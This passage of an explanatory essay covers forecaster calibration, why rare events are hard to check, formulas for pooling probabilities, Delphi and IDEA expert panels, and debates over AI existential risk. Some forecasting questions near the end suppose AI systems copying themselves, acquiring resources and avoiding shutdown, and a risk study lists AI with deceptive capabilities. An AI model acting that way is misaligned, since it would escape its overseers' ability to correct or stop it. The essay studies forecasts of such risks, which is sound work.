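An overconfident person can improve their calibration by learning which of their guesses deserve more trust, or by becoming less confident about everything. The table suggests that both happened in the tournament. Among people working alone, the trained group was 1.4 points less confident than the untrained group and right 0.8 points more often.

Kelly and Mandel's trial of the commercial course gives more reason for doubt. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of large cities before and after the course. The analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges. Averaged over the two tests, their 90% ranges contained the right number only 56% of the time. But they were underconfident about true-or-false statements, where their confidence averaged 12 percentage points below their accuracy. The course greatly improved their ranges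 but worsened their underconfidence about the statements. The analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely than the rest to improve on the other.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence, and note that its materials covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence. The trial had no control group, so taking a similar test twice might explain part of the change. Even so, the course would have looked excellent if judged only by the ranges and harmful if judged only by the statements.

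Someone who gives an event a 1% chance is 99% confident that it won't happen, so becoming less confident means raising that probability. Going from 1% to 5% lowers their confidence by only four percentage points but multiplies the odds of the event by about five. If 1% was right, a habit of lowering confidence that helps with ordinary questions would have made this forecast worse.

### Calibrated forecasters can disagree

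Even perfect training wouldn't bring forecasters into agreement. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 30% chance. Forecaster B gives a 60% chance to 50 of the events, 30 of which happen, and a 0% chance to the other 50, none of which happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet their probabilities differ by 30 percentage points on every event.

Their Brier scores are 0.21 for A and 0.12 for B, counting only the error on "yes". A formula that Mellers and colleagues use to analyze forecasting skill shows where the difference comes from:

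Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

*Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. It is zero for both forecasters. *Variability* depends only on how common the events are, and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 here. *Resolution* measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. It is the average squared gap between the frequency of events at each stated probability and the overall frequency. A uses only one probability, so A's resolution is zero. B's groups have frequencies of 60% and 0%, each 30 percentage points from the overall 30%, so B's resolution is 0.3² = 0.09.

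B is clearly the better forecaster, but two people can have identical scores and still disagree. Suppose Forecaster C also gives 60% to 50 events and 0% to the rest. C's 50 include the same 30 that happen, but a different 20 that don't. C is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.12, like B, but their forecasts differ by 60 percentage points on 40 of the questions. Their records wouldn't show which of them to believe about the next such question. They could do much better if they compared forecasts, since the only events they both gave 60% are the 30 that happened.

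All three forecasters give an average probability of 30%, which is the correct base rate. Training can help people find that figure and make their answers less erratic. Satopää and colleagues' analysis suggests that this second effect was the main benefit of training in the tournament. People still disagree over particular events if they know different things about them. Training improved both calibration and resolution in the trials, but better resolution need not bring two people's forecasts closer together. If A learned what B knows about half of the questions, A's score would improve, and A would then disagree more with anyone who still said 30% to everything.

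### Why rare events are hard to check

A sensible low probability still scores badly if the event happens, so a single outcome, like Ghislaine Maxwell's survival, is weak evidence about who reasoned well. In September 2011, the tournament asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On the Project's scale from 0 to 2, trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

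Checking a probability of 20% takes dozens of similar questions, and checking a much smaller one takes hundreds or thousands. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many independent events a 1% chance, and none happens. If 1% is right, the chance of seeing no events in n questions is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5%, a common threshold for rejecting a claim, only after 299 questions. For a probability of 0.12%, or about one in 830, the same test takes about 2,500 questions. The tournament produced 344 resolved questions in three years, so 2,500 would take about 22 years at that pace. The organizers also tried to avoid questions with probabilities below 10%.

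As with Laplace's rule, a single occurrence matters far more than a long run without one. If someone gives each event a 1% chance, at least one occurrence in the first five questions would be surprising, because the probability is just under 5%. If the forecast is 0.12%, at least one occurrence in the first 42 questions would be about as surprising. After 299 questions without an event, an observer could reject 1% but would still have little idea whether the true figure was 0.5% or 0.01%.

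Ordinary scoring gives forecasters little reason to get such small probabilities right. If an event has a 1% chance, someone who always says 1% will average a Brier score of 0.0099, counting only the probability given to "yes", and someone who always says 0.1% will average 0.00998. A tenfold error therefore worsens the score by less than 1%. The logarithmic score, another common measure, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and would worsen by about 25%. But that difference is also an average over many questions, and the two forecasters would look almost equally good until an event occurred.

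These calculations assume that the events are independent. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue that forecasters who get no feedback between forecasts, and who regard a set of events as interchangeable, should expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten towns on a river a 20% chance of flooding next spring, and believes that either all of them will flood or none will. The forecaster then expects the observed frequency to be either 0% or 100%, so it won't match the 20% forecast even if 20% is a reasonable estimate. Similarly, 300 questions that all depend on the success of one new technology might provide little more evidence than a single question. Two years after publishing her training study with Fischhoff, Lichtenstein wrote with Kadane that efforts to train people to be calibrated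 might be misplaced.

Calibration training seems to help where base rates exist, because even an hour of instruction can improve people's priors by making them look for several comparison classes and think twice before saying 100%. But if two trained forecasters start at 0.1% and 1% for something that has never happened, neither will get the feedback that can correct an ordinary probability such as 80%. Skill at ordinary probabilities is also little help here. In a 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate, so these forecasters could make fairly fine distinctions. That result doesn't show that they could distinguish 0.1% from 1%, which differ by less than one percentage point.

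### Does short-range skill carry over to long-range questions?

The best argument for trusting good short-range forecasters on longer-range questions is that their skill is stable and fairly general. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, on new questions. He also cites a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Someone whose only advantage was following the news closely would probably have lost it at 300 days. Looking for base rates and avoiding unjustified certainty should also be at least as useful when current information is scarce.

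Many of the tournament's questions also lacked an obvious precedent. For example, no country had ever left the euro when forecasters considered whether Greece would. The good results on such questions suggest that judgment can be useful even without a close precedent. But the forecasters could still draw on other currency unions and earlier debt crises. They also found out within months whether they had been right, as the questions in Moore and colleagues' data stayed open for an average of 114 days.

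A forecast 300 days ahead is also very different from one 30 years ahead. Kokotajlo writes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out but much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. Much of the pessimism about long-range forecasting goes back to Tetlock's study of political experts between 1987 and 2003, in which many did worse than chance. According to *Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of Tetlock's book about the study, each expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

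Those experts weren't a fair test of what trained people could do. Moore and colleagues note that the experts had no training in using probabilities, no rewards for accuracy and no prompt feedback. The later tournament provided training and prompt feedback, though not large rewards, and its forecasters did much better. But the difficulty with long-range questions is that forecasters can't get prompt feedback on them.

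In a 2023 study of much longer-range forecasts, Tetlock and several colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, which are easier to forecast than most subjects because they change slowly. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. This suggests that knowledge can remain useful over decades on some subjects, though a good record on one subject does not guarantee a good record on another. The study did not test whether training or success in short tournaments would have helped.

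A strong short-range record is therefore a good reason to take someone's methods seriously, but a weaker reason to accept their probability for an unprecedented event decades away. Better evidence will take decades to collect. Someone who makes 25-year forecasts at the age of 30 will be 55 before they can all be scored. If they then make a second set to test whether they learned from the results, they will be 80 before those can all be scored.

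## What does combining forecasts achieve?

If a decision maker can't tell from track records whom to believe about a rare event, they can still *pool* the forecasts, which means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated formula. A pooled forecast is usually more accurate than the forecast of one person picked at random. But when the forecasts differ widely, the result depends heavily on the formula, and choosing a sensible one requires a view about what the forecasters know and which prior they started from.

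### Three formulas

The *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average, the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters. The *median* is the middle probability when they are sorted, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number. The *geometric mean of odds* is calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the square root for two forecasters (the cube root for three, and so on), and converting the result back to a probability.

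In a 2023 study of people who disagreed about AI, the typical skeptic gave a 0.12% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100, and the typical worried participant gave 20%. The arithmetic mean of these figures is 10.1%. The geometric mean of their odds is the square root of 0.0012 times 0.25, or 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. The choice of formula therefore changes the combined forecast about sixfold, even though the individual forecasts are the same. The formulas also respond differently to the makeup of the group.

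| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.12%, one at 20% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Nine at 0.12%, one at 20% | 2.1% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| One at 0.12%, nine at 20% | 18.0% | 20% | 12.8% |

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of two forecasters has the right picture but can't tell which. The lower figure hardly affects the mean, which would still be about 10% if the skeptic said 0.012% instead of 0.12%. The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks that both are estimating the same number, and that each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low. The same change would reduce it from 1.7% to 0.5%, and it would be zero if anyone in the group said zero. This sensitivity is a drawback for rare events, because people state tiny probabilities unreliably.

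One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that forecasters who agree on the strength of new evidence get the same result whether they pool before or after updating on it. Suppose something happens that both forecasters consider ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Each person's odds rise tenfold, and so does the geometric mean, which gives 15% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 53% and updating first gives 36%. The answers differ because the news surprised the worried forecaster less than the skeptic. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the worried one more weight, but averaging the updated forecasts equally ignores this.

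### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel. If 25 forecasters are each typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 10/√25, or 2 points. But forecasters read the same news and remember the same history, so they often err in the same direction. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, the typical error of an average of n forecasts is

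10 × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

When r is 0.5, an average of 25 forecasts is off by 7.2 points, and an average of a million is still off by 7.1. In the BIN model's terms, averaging removes noise but leaves any bias the group shares.

The Brier score of the arithmetic mean is also always lower (better) than the forecasters' average score, by exactly the variance of their forecasts. If there is no catastrophe, the skeptic and the worried forecaster average 0.020 and their pooled forecast of 10.1% scores 0.010. If there is one, they average 0.819 and the pooled forecast scores 0.809, so the gain is about 0.01 either way. The pooled forecast would beat the average score even if every forecaster were badly wrong, so beating it is weak evidence that the pooled probability is close to right.

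In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered subjects close to this one, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and answered many shorter-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that would place it ahead of 84% of participants. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so pooling forecasts made far more difference than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

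Simple rules were harder to beat. Individual participants did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

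Averaging two forecasts can't produce the right figure when both are too low or both are too high, as happened on two questions in the same tournament. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50, so averaging the two forecasts would have made the superforecasters' figure worse. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year, with medians of 0.32 and 0.60 million tons, compared with an actual 0.01 million.

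### Why an average can be too cautious

Pooling can also go wrong when each forecast is correct given the forecaster's own evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a basket that holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a toss come up heads. Each should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads, since heads is twice as probable with that coin. If both watched the same toss, the right pooled answer is also 2/3. If they watched different tosses, they have seen two heads between them, and the right answer is 4/5. Any average of their forecasts is 2/3, which is too low in the second case.

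The usual remedy is *extremizing*, which moves a pooled probability away from 50%. In 2014, the psychologist Jonathan Baron and several colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, gave two reasons for it. First, each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. If many people say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all those reasons could be much more confident, as in the coin story. Second, the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%, so random errors drag the arithmetic mean toward the middle. A person who ought to say 98% can be far too low but at most two points too high. Using the median largely avoids the second problem but not the first.

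A common method raises the pooled odds to a power above 1. With a power of 2.5, a pooled 60% becomes 73%, 50% stays the same, and 20% becomes 3%. Researchers usually choose the power by testing several on questions with known outcomes.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that extremizing generally improved average forecasts in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, but that averages from teams of superforecasters often needed little or none. These forecasters knew a great deal, but much of their knowledge overlapped because teammates had already shared evidence. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly also seemed to need less extremizing. Satopää and colleagues had expected the opposite, since experts have more information to combine. Perhaps experts on a subject also tend to rely on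 the same sources.

According to *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner, the Project's pooled forecasts beat those of an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Those margins include the effects of training, teamwork and the selection of good forecasters, so the formula accounts for only part of them.

### The prior inside the pool

Moving a combined forecast away from 50% makes sense only if the forecasters started at 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast because it is further from the usual rate, even though it is closer to 50%. They argue that a combined forecast should move away from the forecasters' shared prior, and that several earlier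 methods either set this prior at 50% or left it out.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that two forecasters' combined evidence supports depends on the prior they started from. Suppose two forecasters share a prior, see different evidence, and both arrive at 20%, or odds of 1/4. Suppose also that someone who knew whether the event would happen could learn nothing about one forecaster's evidence from the other's. If their prior was 10%, or odds of 1/9, each must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, because 1/9 × 2.25 = 1/4. Together, the two pieces of evidence give odds of 1/9 × 2.25 × 2.25, or 0.56, which is a probability of 36%. If their prior was 40%, or odds of 2/3, each piece of evidence had a likelihood ratio of 0.375 and counted against the event. Together they give odds of 2/3 × 0.375 × 0.375, or 0.094, which is a probability of 9%.

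For k forecasters with a shared prior and independent evidence, the general formula is

pooled odds = (product of the forecasters' odds) ÷ (prior odds)^(k − 1).

The division is needed because each forecaster's odds already include the prior, so multiplying the odds from k forecasters counts the prior k times when it should be counted only once.

| Shared prior | Two forecasts of 20% combine to |
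|---|---|
| 1% | 86% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 9% |
| 50% | 6% |

Someone who extremizes by squaring the pooled odds would get 6% here, which is the answer for a prior of 50%, so they have chosen that prior without mentioning it. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that essentially any probability model for pooling needs a prior for the event, and they use 50% in their own model for simplicity.

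The formula's pooled forecast for the skeptic and the worried forecaster depends on the prior they are assumed to share. If both had started at 0.12%, the skeptic would have learned nothing, the worried forecaster would hold all the evidence, and the pooled forecast would be 20%. If both had started at 20%, it would be 0.12%, and if both had started at 1%, it would be 2.9%. Any pooled forecast between 0.12% and 20% is correct for some shared prior in that range. They probably didn't share a prior, in which case whoever pools their forecasts has to estimate each person's likelihood ratio separately and then supply a prior of their own. Pooling therefore can't settle a disagreement about priors.

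### When forecasters share evidence

When forecasters have evidence in common, their average forecast needs less extremizing, and sometimes it should be moved toward the prior instead. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two people estimate whether a borrower will default, starting from the flat prior that forecaster A used for the courier. One has seen two loans default and says 75%. The other has seen one default and one repayment, and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the rule that gave the courier's damage rate gives 4/6, or 67%. If they both saw one of the loans, it must have been a default, since the first person saw nothing else. Then two of only three loans defaulted, and the right answer is 3/5, or 60%, which is closer to the prior than the average is.

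A person who hears only "75%" and "50%" can't tell which situation applies. With enough past forecasts and outcomes, a computer can estimate how strongly to extremize. Lichtendahl and colleagues did this with about a million home loans, 8.5% of which ended in default, and 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were bad buys. They combined the forecasts of three statistical programs and found that their method, which includes the base rate, was more accurate than existing methods. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate either the base rate or how much forecasters' evidence overlaps.

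### Delphi

An organizer can get forecasters to exchange their reasons before pooling their estimates, instead of guessing what they share. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the best-known way to do this, the *Delphi method*, in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the procedure. The experts read the same briefing materials, and each privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of where the group agrees and disagrees, including the reasons behind unusual answers. The experts revise their estimates in private, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. The organizer usually takes the mean or median of the final round.

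Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior member of the group, and written reasons let a lone expert with a good point influence the rest. But people also move toward a group's average just because it is the average. A narrower spread in the last round may mean that the forecasters shared evidence, or only that those with outlying forecasts gave in to the group.

The method is slow and expensive. A study with three rounds takes three or four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. An American assessment of accident risks at five nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years.

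### IDEA, and its use on AI risk

A newer variant, *IDEA* (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), lets the experts talk to one another. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a private estimate, usually a low value, a high value and a best guess. The group then sees everyone's figures and discusses them with a facilitator, who tries to bring out evidence that only some members have and differences in how they read the question. The discussion isn't meant to produce a consensus. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organizer combines these by formula.

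*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses this protocol to estimate the harm that people could do with AI. It breaks a risk into the number of people who would try an attack, how often each would try, the chance of success and the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) builds nine such models of cyberattacks. For one of them, nine security experts estimated how each number in the model would change if attackers had AI systems that could solve security tests of increasing difficulty. The experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a facilitated discussion in between.

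The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Some of this is unavoidable, because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count of attackers has no upper limit. The differences also grew as the tests got harder and took the experts further from any AI system they had seen. These differences multiply in an estimate of total harm, so if one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each three times another's, their totals differ by a factor of 27.

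The researchers combined the answers by drawing thousands of random values from each expert's ranges, calculating the total harm each time, and putting all the results into one distribution. That distribution is the arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions, like the pooled distribution from the panel of 339 AI specialists. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact totals for decisions. They expect publishing each component to be more useful, because critics can then say which number they reject.

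Comparing human experts with panels of language models shows why the wording of a question matters. Lorenz and Fritz had language models play all the roles in a Delphi study, with five differently described "experts" on each panel. On the model of ransomware attacks, the language models' answers differed systematically from the human experts'. The written reasons showed that one question left it unclear what the experts should take as given. After the researchers reworded it and reran the panels, the estimates became consistent. On questions with known answers, such panels were usually within a few percentage points of the truth, but the ranges their members gave contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Five copies of one model also share the same training, so their errors are probably far from independent.

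AI developers have no standard method to follow. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define the term. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on what counts as state of the art, and they list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the obstacles.

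### Should better forecasters count for more?

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on a test. Along with the forecasting questions, they answer perhaps ten questions from the same field whose answers the organizer knows and they don't. For each question, they give a median and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.

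Cooke's method then scores each expert on calibration and on how narrow their ranges are. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine of the answers. The chance that they would contain five or fewer is about 0.2%, so an expert who does that badly gets almost no weight. (The full test also checks whether the answers fall evenly on either side of the expert's medians.) Narrowness counts because very wide ranges would contain every answer. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The pooled forecast is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

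Critics doubt that the weights measure a lasting skill, because with only ten questions some experts will do well by luck. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that Cooke's evidence relied too much on testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. When Clemen tested them on different questions, he found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke answered in 2017 with 33 newer studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecasts. On a measure that combines calibration with narrow ranges, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but their ranges were much more informative.

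This is fairly good evidence that the weights carry over from one set of answerable questions to another in the same field. It doesn't show whether they carry over to questions that have no data, because testing the weights requires known answers. Lorenz and Fritz treat good results on similar, checkable questions as necessary for any reliable estimator, but not as proof that its other estimates are right. An organizer also has to decide which checkable questions are similar enough, which is another choice of reference class.

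Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament would give roughly the same pooled probability of existential catastrophe as weighting them equally. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views of long-term risks. The weighting would not bring optimists and pessimists together either, since both groups include accurate short-range forecasters.

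### A Delphi study of 272 AI experts

The largest recent attempt to apply the Delphi method to AI shows how much experts can still disagree after using it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from privacy loss to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk they had relevant knowledge of, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, far short of human extinction. Before each later round, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them.

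If governments and companies took no new precautions, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With practical and affordable precautions, that estimate dropped to 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

The 95% confidence interval around that 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average, not how closely they agreed. It would shrink with more experts even if they disagreed just as much. About 120 people claimed expertise in this risk. If all of them rated it, an interval of that width implies that their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, larger than the average itself. Many experts must have answered well below 21.5%, and some far above it. Because the study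 reports arithmetic means, the high answers pull the average up considerably. A geometric mean of odds would almost certainly be lower.

The experts came closer to agreement on who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it, both rated from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most matched it exactly. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings qualified, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The rule exaggerates the contrast a little, because a median of 5 on a five-point scale requires about half the answers to be 5, while a median of 3 doesn't require that many 3s.

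The experts gave overall severity scores that clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed most, and sharply, about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed less about cybercrime, which has a record to start from, than about dangerous capabilities, AI systems with conflicting goals and the concentration of power, for which no base rates exist. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method shows these disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

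The design may have contributed to this, because in later rounds the form already contained each person's earlier answers, and leaving them alone took the least effort. Further rounds also could not have corrected an error that the whole panel shared. For example, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and the panelists rated the dangers they had chosen to study. The researchers suggest that a method built around disagreement might do better, such as adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify exactly where they disagree.

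## Why did months of discussion not settle the dispute over AI catastrophe?

Delphi panelists read each other's reasons but rarely have to answer an opponent. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who disagreed about AI argue with one another for months. Both times, the participants finished almost as far apart as they had started.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other threats. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later joined mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its reasons. Participants could revise their forecasts as they went along.

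Organizers can't easily reward accuracy on a question about 2100, and they can't reward it at all if humanity goes extinct. They scored short-range forecasts against what happened, but on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say and for writing persuasive explanations. This gave participants a reason to learn how their opponents thought, but not to agree with them, so a superforecaster could correctly predict that the typical expert would say 3% while still believing the probability was 0.4%.

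The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every threat, but the gap was much wider for AI than for nuclear war or disease. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about how AI would develop over the next few years.

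The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that two months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that team discussions had dwindled.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

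The institute designed its second project, an adversarial collaboration, partly to test these explanations. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

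The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers thought the event would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022.

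| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. In odds, the concerned group's median was still 208 times the skeptics', down from 333 times.

Some of these changes in forecasts had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking more interest in AI risk. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and regulators were starting to respond. One skeptic raised a forecast just to correct a typing error. Another raised a forecast after realizing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120, then lowered it again after working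 out how many deaths such a collapse implied.

In the tournament, the two median forecasts of extinction had differed by a factor of only eight in odds. The gap in 2023 was much larger, mainly because the organizers had picked people from the two extremes. The skeptics had also finished one long round of argument with forecasts below 1%, so their resistance to a second round is weak evidence about how newcomers would respond to the same arguments.

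### Did the two sides understand each other?

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarize the other's view. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind.

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that arguments without real examples deserve little weight. Concerned participants gave nearly the same list when asked for the skeptics' best arguments. The skeptics described the concerned group's case about as well, citing the speed of recent progress and the difficulty of *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.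 They also listed an argument that the concerned group seldom used itself, that an extreme danger calls for caution even when it is unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence against poor engagement as an explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, since people can list an opponent's arguments without understanding why others find them convincing. Some participants thought the other group still misunderstood them or had its facts wrong, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics. But after 80 hours, the skeptics had very probably heard the case for worry.

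### Would events before 2030 change their minds?

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, they could wait and see who was right. Participants therefore looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's probability on the main question. They and the staff suggested about 250. The institute turned 33 of these ideas into questions that took participants about ten minutes each. It also asked them to spend about an hour on each of four other questions, some of which were refined versions of the first 33. For each question, participants estimated the probability that an event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe each person should give if the event didn't happen.

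A question is a good crux if its answer could change a forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of doing so. Suppose someone puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will be copying themselves and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If that happens, their forecast rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues measure a question's *value of information* by comparing it with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. This question is worth about 2% as much as the oracle, which puts it among the better ones. The best question for the typical concerned participant was worth 5%, and the best for the typical skeptic 10%.

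The next table gives medians for four of the cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
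| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.)

Answering several popular questions would have done little to settle the dispute. The median participant in either group would not change their estimate of the risk if American growth averaged 4% a year, or if a law required tests before AI systems are released. Much faster growth would not bring the groups together either, because participants disagreed about what it would mean. Concerned participants gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and skeptics gave 2%. But ten of the 22 thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would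 be a sign of less, because people would evidently have kept powerful AI under control, and four thought it would make no difference.

Arithmetic also limits how far skeptics could expect to move. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%. One skeptic, who had started at one in 100 million, realized this during a call. The skeptic guessed there was a 50% chance that the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upward, then saw that it must already be too low and raised it tenfold. The skeptic then raised it tenfold again, to one in a million, and admitted to having very little logic for the second increase.

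Forecasts that depended on an imagined event were also unstable. For one question, participants had to suppose that AI had caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. When concerned participants had ten minutes to think, their median probability of an existential catastrophe in that case was 37%, higher than their starting median. When they had an hour, it was 17%, lower than their starting median.

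### Blake, Yael and the best crux

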